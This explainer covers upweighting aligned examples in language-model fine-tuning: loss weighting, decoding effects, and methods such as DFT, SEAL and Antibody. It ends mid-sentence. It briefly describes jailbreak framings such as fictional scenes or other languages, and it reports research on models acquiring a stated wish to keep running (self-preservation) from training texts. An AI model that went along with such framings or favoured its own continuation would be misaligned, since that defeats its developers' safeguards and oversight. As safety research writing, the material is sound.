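# Upweighting aligned examples in fine-tuning

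## What it means to give aligned examples more weight

Upweighting aligned examples is a method for changing how a language model behaves. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a pretrained model further on example prompts and answers, which raises the probability of those answers. Upweighting makes answers count for more than the rest if they show the behaviour developers want, such as honesty, a certain tone, or a refusal to help with a crime.

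SFT is rarely the only training a model gets after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside two other methods: preference fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to people's judgements of which answers are better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains it on tasks where success can be checked. SFT teaches format and prepares the model to follow instructions. Later stages can therefore strengthen or undo the effects of a weighted SFT dataset.

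*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates preference training with two answers to a user who asks how to embezzle money. One is a refusal that mentions that embezzling is a felony, and the other starts with advice on fake expense reports. Suppose that an SFT dataset has 40 refusals and 60 compliant answers to requests like this one, perhaps because someone gathered it from many sources and checked little of it. Ordinary SFT pulls the model towards both kinds of answer. Weighting makes the refusals count for more, either through extra copies or through a larger penalty when the model predicts them badly.

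The refusals are the aligned examples here, and "aligned" means only that they match what the developers chose to reward. The procedure itself doesn't favour refusals, so if the developers gave the extra weight to the compliant answers instead, the same training would produce a model that explains expense fraud more readily.

### From token probabilities to whole answers

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the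 calculation.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Such products shrink quickly. If every token in a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.12. The probability of one particular refusal is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will refuse. A refusal can be worded in countless ways, and the probability of refusing is the sum over all of them. A few dozen example refusals are useful only if training on them makes refusals in general more likely, including those worded differently from the examples.

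Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the loss. In SFT, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer, usually averaged over the answer's tokens. A token with probability 0.9 contributes a loss of about 0.11, and a token with probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6, so the loss is largest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, raising the probability of the example answer lowers the total probability of the others.

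Developers often compute the loss only on the answer, not on the user's request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that loss on the request wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise requests. Training also supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, whatever the model would have produced itself. A model fine-tuned on refusals therefore practises continuing a refusal that has already begun well, but gets no practice in turning back once it has begun to comply with words such as "Start by creating".

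Upweighting is a small change to this procedure. Google's lesson *Class-imbalanced datasets* explains it as multiplying the loss on chosen examples. Its toy dataset has 200 sunflowers and 2 roses. The developer keeps only one sunflower in 25, so that roses appear often enough for the model to learn them, and then multiplies the loss on each remaining sunflower by 25 to restore the true proportions of the data. Developers who upweight refusals instead want the model's answers to depart from the proportions in the data. In the running case, which has 40 refusals and 60 compliant answers, a weight of three gives the refusals about as much influence on training as 120 would have.

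### More probable, most probable, almost certain

A claim that training "made the model refuse" can mean at least three things. Suppose the pretrained model refuses the embezzlement request 5% of the time. If fine-tuning raises this to 30%, refusal is six times as probable, but the model still usually complies. At 60%, refusal is the most probable response. At 99.9%, it is almost certain. What a user sees at each level depends on how the program picks tokens.

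Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. The table uses these invented percentages and is simplified so that a single token determines whether the model refuses.

| Chance of refusing | Greedy decoding | Sampling, 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (before training) | complies | about 50 refusals |
| 30% (more probable than before) | complies | about 300 refusals |
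| 60% (most probable) | refuses | about 600 refusals |
| 99.9% (almost certain) | refuses | about 999 refusals |

Greedy decoding hides both the improvement from a 5% to a 30% chance of refusal and the large gap between 60% and 99.9%. A developer who tests only with greedy decoding could see a perfect record at 60%. But Jurafsky and Martin note that large language models in practice mostly use sampling, because greedy text is generic and repetitive. Under sampling, the model at 60% complies four times in ten. Users can also retry. In ten independent tries, the chance of getting at least one compliant answer is more than 99% if the model has a 60% chance of refusing each time, and still about 10% if it has a 99% chance.

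Real answers add a complication because greedy decoding compares single tokens rather than whole behaviours. For example, a model might open refusals with "I" (25%), "Sorry" (20%) or "Embezzling" (15%), and always open compliant answers with "Start" (40%). Refusing is then more probable, at 60%, but greedy decoding begins the compliant answer because "Start" is the most probable token.

A setting called temperature lies between the two methods. The program divides all scores by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between them. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. An operator can therefore make the most probable token almost certain without further training, or use a high temperature to make the probabilities more even.

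A finished model does not always give its most probable kind of response. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 5.1% under greedy decoding and 23.6% at a temperature of 1.0. Greedy decoding should in principle always produce the same answer, and Larsen attributes the 5.1% to rounding on graphics chips and inconsistent labelling.

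These shares overstate the danger somewhat, because they also count shifts from refusal to a partial answer. The differences between topics are more informative. Of 112 requests that touched on copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suggests that safety training is clear about self-harm but ambiguous about copyright. If so, the same kind of training made refusals almost certain for self-harm but unpredictable for copyright.

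### Over-fitting and brittle behaviour

More weight is an obvious way to push a refusal from 60% towards 99.9%, and it carries two risks.

Over-fitting means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new cases suffers. A student who memorises poor study materials has a similar problem and, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes it, panics when the exam phrases a question slightly differently. An over-fitted model might refuse the embezzlement request when it is worded exactly as in the training data but answer a paraphrase of it.

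Brittle behaviour holds in conditions like those of training and fails when they change. A driver who has practised only on dry roads may handle unfamiliar dry roads well and still skid on ice. This differs from over-fitting, because the driver's skill does carry over to new roads of the same kind. Similarly, a model might refuse every paraphrase of a request in an ordinary English chat but comply when the request is framed as a scene for a novel or written in a language absent from the examples. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can reveal over-fitting but not brittleness, because it shares the conditions of training.

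Models also make the opposite error, called over-refusal. A model that has learned to refuse any request that mentions embezzlement will refuse to help an auditor who asks how to detect it.

### History

Weighting by repetition is older than chat assistants. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a pretraining mixture that did not sample datasets in proportion to their size. The developers made two or three passes over the datasets they judged better, and less than one full pass over a large web crawl. They accepted "a small amount of overfitting" in exchange for better text. They chose the weights for quality rather than to encourage any particular behaviour.

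Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, used a small set of chosen examples to change how models behave. They wrote positions on eight sensitive topics, such as that beauty is subjective, and had a professional writer answer 80 questions in line with them. Seventy of the questions were on broad subjects, and ten were on topics the model had handled badly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters for two passes over this set, with a loss weight of 1.0 on the answer and 0.1 on the question.

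Human raters, who did not know which model had produced which text, judged that the fine-tuned models matched the written positions better than the originals did, and the largest models improved most. Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on neutral, well-written passages from books and Wikipedia. On an automatic measure of toxicity, the controls scored between the originals and the values-targeted models, so good prose explains part of the gain and the chosen content explains more. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, which is evidence against mere memorising. However, all 40 used the same question-and-answer format, so the result provides little evidence about brittleness. Solaiman and Dennison wrote the positions from a United States perspective, and they concede that the process could in theory support "nearly any position".

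Two years later Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made the case for small datasets in general. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues explained this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which style or format to use with people. On that view, extra weight on refusals selects a behaviour the model can already produce.

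The evidence on safety was weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed a full or partial refusal. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. Because the model answered each prompt only once, the test cannot show whether it would always fail on the same four malicious prompts or fail 40% of the time on every one of the ten.

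Later work gives the superficial alignment hypothesis mixed support. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to give a pretrained model only the shallow part of what alignment training adds. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but it fell short on tasks that need more knowledge. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supports the hypothesis with a measure of how much information an adaptation requires. About 4,400 bits, roughly the size of a short paragraph, were enough to bring one 32-billion-parameter model to 72% on school mathematics problems, where the unadapted models scored between 3% and 30%. Those experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, so they apply to refusals only by analogy.

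Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, applied the idea to pretraining. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, March 2025), he argued that a model trained to predict texts about AI systems with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt such goals. One remedy he proposed was "upweighting positive data", which means making texts that depict well-behaved AI count for more. An SFT example is itself a refusal to help an embezzler, whereas Turner's positive data would include a story or essay in which an AI system refuses.

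Commenters on the post raised objections. Bronson Schoen looked at the training texts that an earlier analysis had linked to a model's stated wish to keep running. The post had cited one of them, a script about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the next most influential text was about a man facing a snake in the desert. This suggests that a model can pick up self-preservation without stories about AI. Another commenter, Raemon, expected the effect to matter for early systems and to fade once much more capable ones could work out the same strategies themselves. Turner replied that the worry had always been about a model's dispositions, since a model can know about deception without being disposed to deceive. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was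 probably real. Researchers have since tested it in controlled pretraining runs.

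## Ways of weighting examples and tokens

Weighted SFT reduces a weighted sum of the losses on the training examples:

L = −Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the example answer and wᵢ is the weight on that pair. If every weight is one, this is ordinary SFT. In the running case, a weight of three on the refusals gives them 120 of the 180 units of weight. The weights can come from the developer, a scoring program, the model's own probabilities or a separate round of optimisation.

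### Copying an example or multiplying its loss

Copying an example k times gives the same total loss as multiplying its loss by k. The two methods can still change the model differently, because training processes small batches and adjusts the model after each one. Three copies of a refusal usually land in different batches, so if the first copy makes the refusal more probable, the later ones cause smaller adjustments. A tripled loss causes one adjustment, based on the model at that moment.

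The difference between multiplying the loss and copying examples matters more for large weights. Suppose ten of 100 examples have a weight of 20 and each batch holds ten examples. If the developer multiplies the loss, about a third of the batches contain none of the heavy examples while others contain two or three, so the loss varies widely between batches. If the developer instead includes 20 copies of each heavy example, the dataset grows to 290 items and a typical batch contains about seven copies. Many training programs also cap the size of each adjustment, which can cancel part of the effect of multiplying the loss but has less effect on copies spread across batches.

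Multiplication takes less compute than copying, because tripling the 40 refusals by copying them means processing 180 examples per pass instead of 100. Multiplication also allows weights such as 2.5, which copying can only approximate by drawing examples at random in proportion to their weights.

Answer length can act as an unintended weight. Some programs average the loss over the tokens of each answer, and others add it up. If a program adds it up, 40 refusals of 20 tokens each, even at triple weight, contribute only 2,400 weighted tokens, while 60 compliant answers of 200 tokens each contribute 12,000. The refusals still supply only a sixth of the total.

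In all these cases, the ratio between weights is what matters. Multiplying every weight by ten does not change which model minimises the loss. With plain gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, it makes each step ten times as long, just as a learning rate ten times higher would. The common optimiser AdamW removes most of that effect too. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of the gradient, the slope of the loss used to choose the direction of each step, and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Both the numerator and the denominator grow tenfold, so the factor cancels. The absolute size of the weights matters only when the loss has another term, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model. Multiplying every example's weight by ten then cuts the penalty's relative influence to a tenth.

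### Weights from a score

A developer cannot set the weights of a million examples by hand, but a program can give each example a reward, a number that scores how good the text is. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of using these rewards in pretraining. The same formulas apply to SFT.

Filtering gives a weight of one to text whose reward exceeds a threshold and zero to the rest. If the total amount of training is fixed, filtering also repeats the remaining text. Korbak and colleagues kept it fixed, so their filtered models made several passes over that text.

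Reward-weighted regression replaces the threshold with a smooth curve:

w = exp(R / β)

R is the reward, and β controls how strongly it affects the weight. If a refusal has a reward of 1 and a compliant answer has a reward of 0, the refusal counts about 7.4 times as much at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times as much at β = 0.1. The choice of β can therefore matter more than the scores. A very large β makes the weights nearly equal, as in ordinary SFT, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring examples.

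Advantage-weighted regression uses the advantage, which is the reward minus the reward to be expected at that point in the text:

w = exp((R − V) / β)

If β is 0.5, an answer that scores 0.9 when 0.9 was expected gets a weight of 1, while one that scores 0.5 when 0.1 was expected gets about 2.2. Reward-weighted regression would reverse the order, giving them weights of about 6.0 and 2.7. The expected score, V, comes from a small extra component trained alongside the language model to predict the reward.

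Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using automatic scorers: a classifier for toxic language, a detector of personal information and a checker of Python code style. Every method reduced undesirable content compared with ordinary pretraining, but labelling text as good or bad balanced good behaviour and general ability more reliably than any of the weightings. Weighting mainly adds one scoring pass over the data and, for the advantage, the extra component. It also reproduces the scorer's mistakes. If a classifier gives high rewards to all polite text, a polite explanation of expense fraud gets a high weight.

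### How many examples are left

Unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With 100 equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one example has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1. If ten examples have weight 20 and the other ninety have weight 1, the weights sum to 290 and their squares sum to 4,090, so the effective sample size is 84,100 / 4,090, or about 21. In the table, there are always ten favoured examples, and only their weight changes.

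| Weight on each of ten favoured examples | Their share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 7.4 (β = 0.5) | 45% | 42 |
| 20 | 69% | 21 |
| 22,000 (β = 0.1) | over 99.9% | 10 |

The effective sample size falls less in the running example, where giving 40 refusals a weight of three and the 60 other answers a weight of one leaves about 77 effective examples. Copying an example has the same effect as multiplying its weight, because 20 copies of a refusal contain no more information than one.

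The formula uses only the weights, so it treats ten nearly identical refusals as ten separate examples and can overstate how much variety is left. A low value is not always bad, because the 79 examples "lost" in the third row may be ones the developer did not want the model to imitate.

### Weights from the model's own probabilities

A model's predictions can also supply the weights, with no outside scorer. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known recent version, derived by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning.

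In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes each answer more probable in proportion to its reward. If the reward is 1 for reproducing the example refusal to the embezzlement request word for word and 0 otherwise, a model that produces that refusal with probability p earns the reward in a fraction p of its tries. SFT trains on the refusal every time. To match SFT on average, reinforcement learning would have to count each success 1/p times. An example with a probability of 0.5 would then count twice, and one with a probability of 0.001 would count 1,000 times.

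Wu and colleagues blame this hidden factor for unstable training and for models that memorise rare examples. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's own probability:

L_DFT = −Σ [pₜ] log pₜ

The square brackets mean that training treats this pₜ as a fixed number, so the model cannot lower the loss just by shrinking the weight. Softmax turns the model's token scores into probabilities. SFT pushes up the score of the example's token with a strength of 1 − p, and DFT with a strength of p(1 − p).

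| Probability of the example's token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives low probability, and DFT on tokens with a probability near 0.5. The table also shows a limit to the 1/p argument. Improbable tokens can dominate a batch under SFT, but the push on any one score never exceeds 1.

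DFT requires changing one line of code and needs no additional model. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 100,000 worked problems. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 15.92 to 31.58 with DFT but only to 18.01 with SFT. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which favours methods like DFT that concentrate probability on fewer tokens. Part of the gain may therefore come from less random output rather than better reasoning.

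The weights have to apply to individual tokens. When Wu and colleagues weighted each whole answer by its probability, the trained model's average score was 15.75, slightly below the untrained model's. The probabilities of long answers differ so widely that a few examples receive almost all the weight.

On factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to DFT reinforcing what the model already predicts, and they warn that it may work poorly on hard or under-represented examples.

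Refusals can be examples of that kind. If a pretrained model starts a refusal only 5% of the time, DFT gives the first word of the refusal a weight of about 0.05. Later words, which are easy to predict once a refusal has begun, get nearly full weight. Training would then teach the model to finish refusals more than to start them. Focal loss, an older method that Wu and colleagues discuss as the opposite of theirs, multiplies the loss by a power of 1 − p and so favours improbable examples. DFT makes more sense for a behaviour that the model already shows fairly often.

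### Importance weights and clipping

Qin and Springenberg proposed importance-weighted SFT in 2025. It starts from the fact that SFT on good answers maximises a lower bound on the reward that a model would earn in reinforcement learning. A better choice of weights can bring the bound closer to the true reward. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the general form of the weight:

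w = q(y | x) / p_data(y | x)

The denominator of each weight is the answer's probability under p_data, the process that produced the dataset. The numerator is its probability under an auxiliary distribution q, which the developer can choose. If q equals p_data, every weight is one and the method is ordinary SFT.

The bound comes from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the current model's probability for the answer divided by q. The two sides are equal only when u is 1, so the bound is tightest when q stays close to the current model. The developer can use a recent copy of the model as q. An answer then gets a weight of 2 if its probability under the copy is twice its probability under the data source. Nobody knows how likely a human writer would have been to produce a given refusal, so the developer has to estimate the weight's denominator with a model.

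Zhu, Su and colleagues prove that DFT corresponds to one particular choice of q and gives a tighter bound than SFT whenever the model assigns some examples higher probability than others. They also identify a feedback loop in which probable answers get more weight and so become even more probable, and the model drifts from its starting point. To limit this drift, they add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

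On medical questions, with Llama-2-7B and 10,000 training examples, the anchored version of DFT averaged 42.03, compared with 33.37 for SFT, 31.38 for the model before fine-tuning and 29.19 for DFT. The penalty alone does not explain the gain, since SFT with a KL penalty scored only 30.95. With 100,000 examples, DFT overtook SFT, 38.06 to 35.71, so its weakness on medical knowledge depended on the amount of data.

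Clipping is another way to limit such drift. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under a slightly older copy. Once the ratio passes 1 + ε, the token has no effect on training. With ε at 0.28, a token that had a probability of 0.10 in the older copy stops contributing once it reaches 0.128. It can contribute again after training replaces the older copy with a newer one. The method is closely related to importance-weighted SFT but differs from it because the ratio compares two versions of the model and doesn't account for the source of the data.

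The clipped version also needs the older copy's probabilities, but the model loses less of what it could do before. After training on mathematics with the clipped version, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.25 on tests from other fields, compared with 50.49 after SFT and 52.70 before any fine-tuning. On the mathematics tests it scored slightly lower than with SFT, at 35.93 against 36.80. The largest difference was on a test of following instructions, where the score fell from 78.10 to 33.45 with SFT and to 69.75 with the clipped version. The ceiling that protects old abilities also slows the learning of new ones, so a developer who wants refusals to go from rare to almost certain has to refresh the older copy many times.

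### Weights on parts of an answer

Some parts of a training example matter more than others. Solaiman and Dennison accounted for this by giving questions a tenth of the weight of answers. A more recent method applies the same idea to models that write out their reasoning before a final answer, and it trains on preference pairs instead of single examples.

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one chosen as better and the other rejected, like the refusal and the fraud advice in the embezzlement case. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs with this loss:

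L = −log σ( γ [ log p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen) − log p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected) ] )

p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training, γ is a scaling constant and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the fraud advice, the bracketed term becomes about 1.39 and, with γ at 1, the loss falls to 0.22. Unlike SFT, DPO directly penalises the bad answer.

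Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, examined harmful requests that had got past a model trained to reason about safety. In about 15% of these failures, the model either reasoned correctly and then gave an unsafe answer, or reasoned badly and gave a safe one. Ordinary DPO treats the whole text as one unit, so it does not distinguish errors in the reasoning from errors in the answer.

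One method computes separate DPO losses for the reasoning and the final answer, then takes their weighted sum. Another language model scores how harmful each part is. Each part's weight is its share of the total difference in harmfulness between the preferred and rejected responses. If the scores differ by 1 point for the reasoning and 4 for the final answer, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. This concentrates training on the part that did more to make the rejected response worse.

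Producing the data takes the most work, since the model has to write several candidate answers to each prompt and the judge has to score them all. Hu and colleagues tested the trained models with 20 kinds of jailbreak, which are ways of disguising or rewording harmful requests so that a model complies. With separate weights, the attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 3.41% of the time on average, against 9.11% with ordinary DPO. Most of that gap came from requests in other languages, where the rates were 4.14% and 26.41%. Ordinary DPO did slightly better on undisguised harmful requests, at 6.59% against 8.41%. For the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were almost the same, at 0.81% and 1.00%. The separate weights seem to help mainly where ordinary DPO leaves a particular weakness.

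### Weights learned from trusted examples

Scores and judges need someone to define what makes an example good. A developer can instead collect a small set of trusted examples and look for the weights that help a model do well on them.

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats weighting the data as two nested problems. The inner problem is to fine-tune a model on the weighted data, and the outer problem is to choose weights that give the resulting model a low loss on a trusted "safe" dataset. Solving the nested problem exactly would require a complete fine-tuning run for every adjustment of the weights, so SEAL alternates between updating the model and updating the weights.

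The full algorithm compares two copies of the model, one trained on both the safe data and the weighted data, and the other trained on the weighted data alone. Suppose an answer about fake expense reports has a loss of 3.0 under the first copy and 1.0 under the second. Training on the safe data has made that answer harder to fit, which suggests a conflict, so the algorithm lowers the answer's weight. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues used a variant that needs less compute. It keeps only the copy trained on both datasets and lowers the weights of examples on which that copy has a high loss.

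SEAL is a learned filter that uses its learned weights only to rank the examples. The developer keeps the top share, usually 80%, for the final fine-tuning run.

The fine-tuning data combined 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges. GPT-4 compared each fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model's answers to harmful requests with those of a model trained on all the data. It chose the SEAL model's answers 69.29% of the time and those of a model trained on a random 80% of the data 56.31% of the time. Fine-tuning without selection took 16 hours. Training the ranking added 14 to 20 hours, but a developer can reuse the ranking for other models.

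On another model, Merlinite-7B, SEAL's advantage over random selection depended on how much data was kept. When Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the data, random selection improved safety over standard SFT by 15.2 points and SEAL improved it by about 14.5. When they kept 80%, random selection gained 5.0 points and SEAL gained between 15.7 and 19.1. Training on less of a contaminated dataset therefore also protects a model, even when the examples are chosen at random. SEAL's learned ranking is worth using when the developer wants to keep most of the data.

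Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, avoid the second training process. Their In-Context Approximation (ICA) relies on the observation that showing a model a few examples in its prompt has an effect similar to training on them. The program measures the loss on a training answer twice, once normally and once with trusted examples in the prompt, and subtracts:

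score = loss without trusted examples − loss with them

Suppose trusted refusals in the prompt lower the loss on another refusal from 2.0 to 0.8 and raise the loss on a compliant answer from 1.0 to 1.5. The scores are 1.2 and −0.5. Within each batch, the program rescales the scores so that the highest becomes a weight of 1 and the lowest a weight of 0. So even in a batch of only good refusals, the lowest-scoring one gets a weight of 0.

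ICA added about 1.5% to the running time, compared with roughly 10% for an older method that trains a separate reference model. On a general instruction dataset, GPT-4o judged the outputs of ICA-weighted models closer to the target answers than those of unweighted SFT in 71% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the model. Against the older method, ICA won about half the time, so its advantage there is the smaller increase in running time. Zhang and colleagues measured closeness to target answers, not safety. Whether ICA makes refusals more reliable depends on the trusted examples, and they warn that an unrepresentative set can hurt performance on new cases.

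### Weights from a comparison with refusal

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data has a different problem. The model already refuses harmful requests, and the customer's data may undo this. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, use the existing refusals to set the weights. For each training prompt, the program compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a stock refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

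r = log [ p(given answer | x) / p(refusal | x) ]

A softmax over the batch, here with a temperature of 1, turns these scores into weights. If a correct solution to a math problem is 100 times as probable as a refusal, and the fraud advice is a tenth as probable as a refusal, the solution gets 1,000 times the weight of the fraud advice. The scores change during training, and the gap widens as the model learns the customer's legitimate task.

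Antibody protects a model's existing refusals but is poorly suited to teaching new ones. A refusal in the customer's data is about as probable as the stock refusal, so its score is near zero and it gets much less weight than an ordinary helpful answer. A model with no safety training would also produce the wrong weights, because it would assign the fraud advice a higher probability than a refusal.

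For that reason, the full method includes a resource-intensive preparatory stage that makes the model harder to push towards harmful answers before the customer's data arrives. Each weighted step also requires computing the probability of the stock refusal for every example. With this method, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to an average of 7.04% of malicious prompts across four customer datasets, compared with 33.57% after standard SFT.

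Nguyen and colleagues also added the parts one at a time for a dataset of mathematics problems in which 20% of the examples were harmful. Standard SFT gave a harmful rate of 23.94%. The main preparatory step cut this to 13.02%, the weighting cut the remaining rate by about two thirds to 4.44%, and a further preparatory step cut it to 1.24%. The weighting also lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 16.00% to 13.83%, and the last step recovered about half of that loss.

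### Constraints that set their own weights

A developer usually cares about a result, such as refusing a certain request at least 95% of the time, rather than the weight used to achieve it. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) lets the developer specify the result and leaves the weights to the algorithm. In its safety experiment, the model must stay close to a helpful reference model while meeting two conditions. The probability of a refusal must be above one threshold for every harmful prompt and, to guard against over-refusal, below another for every harmless prompt.

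Each condition has its own number, called a multiplier. While the model violates the condition, the multiplier grows, and once the model satisfies it with room to spare, the multiplier shrinks towards zero. The weight on a prompt works out as

w = max(0, λ + 2αv)

where λ is the multiplier, v is the amount by which the model violates the condition (negative if it has room to spare) and α is a fixed constant. With α at 1 and λ at 0.5, a violation of 0.4 gives a weight of 1.3, and a margin of 0.3 on the safe side gives a weight of zero. Training effort moves away from requests that the model already refuses and towards those it still answers.

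Ordinary upweighting uses one fixed multiplier for all the refusals. Hounie and colleagues tested how well a larger fixed weight could replace individual ones in a task where a model ranks passages of text. The larger weight reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones almost unchanged, because most of the added effort went to cases that were already easy. In the safety experiment, the average violation among the worst 5% of prompts was 0.32 with a fixed weight and 0.09 with individual multipliers.

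With individual multipliers, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model refused all the harmful test prompts, and its win rate on a helpfulness test fell by 5%. With methods that constrained only the average, and with the other baselines, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. The algorithm has to store and update one number per condition, and the developer has to choose the thresholds.

Labelling errors are a greater danger here than under a fixed weight. If someone has marked an auditor's harmless question as harmful, the model may never satisfy the condition, and the multiplier keeps growing. Hounie and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed version that permits some violation of each condition but penalizes it. This version recovered some of the lost helpfulness, but the model refused fewer of the harmful prompts.

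## Theory: how weights change the probability of an answer

The methods above differ in how they set the weights. The effect of a given weight on the probability of an answer has an exact formula in one idealised case, where the model can match any set of probabilities and training continues until the loss reaches its minimum.

### The end point of weighted training

Suppose a dataset contains the same embezzlement request 100 times, word for word, with 30 refusals and 70 compliant answers. For each answer y, let f(y) be its share of the examples, w(y) its weight and p(y) the probability that the model gives it. The weighted loss is

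L = −Σ w(y) f(y) log p(y)

To find the minimum, divide each product w(y) f(y) by their total, Z. The results add up to one, so they form a probability distribution, q, and the loss becomes

L = Z × [H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)]

H(q), the entropy of q, measures how spread out q is and does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when p and q are identical. Training therefore ends at

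p(y) = w(y) f(y) / Z

An answer's final probability is proportional to its weight times its frequency. Statisticians use the same principle in importance weighting, which makes the weighted loss on an unrepresentative sample equal, on average, to the loss on the population of interest (Kimura and Hino, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, 2024).

If each refusal has weight w and each compliant answer has weight 1, the chance of refusing is 30w / (30w + 70). It passes one half when w exceeds 7/3.

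| Weight on each refusal | Chance of refusing | Chance of a compliant answer in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 7/3 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 68% | 98% |
| 20 | about 90% | 67% |
| 231 | 99% | 10% |
| 2,331 | 99.9% | 1% |

The weight multiplies the odds of refusing, which start at 3 to 7. A weight of five raises the probability of refusing from 30% to 68%, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% requires making the weight ten times larger. No finite weight makes refusal certain, but deleting the 70 compliant answers would. When the same prompt has conflicting answers, removing the bad ones is therefore more effective than any weight on the good ones.

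### The most probable behaviour and the most probable text

The formula applies to each wording separately. Suppose the 30 refusals are all worded differently, while the 70 compliant answers are copies of one text. At a weight of five, each refusal has a probability of 5/220, or about 2.3%, and the compliant text has 70/220, or about 32%. The model refuses 68% of the time when its answers are sampled, but its most probable answer is the advice on fake expense reports.

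Any one refusal becomes more probable than the compliant text only when the weight exceeds 70, and by then the total chance of refusing is about 97%. If all 30 refusals shared one wording, a weight just above 7/3 would be enough. A developer who checks only the model's most probable answer could therefore conclude that training on varied refusals had failed, even though the model refuses most of the time.

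Here, greedy decoding produces a refusal if all 30 refusals open with the same word. If they are split evenly among five opening words, each word has a probability of about 14%, so greedy decoding starts the compliant text instead.

A model that fits the data perfectly gives zero probability to any refusal that is not among the 30, whatever the weight, because that refusal has a frequency of zero. Such a model is a lookup table, with no entry for a paraphrased request. Real models do better because all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one request also changes the answers to others.

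### What one training step does

For a single token, the gradient of the weighted loss with respect to the model's scores is

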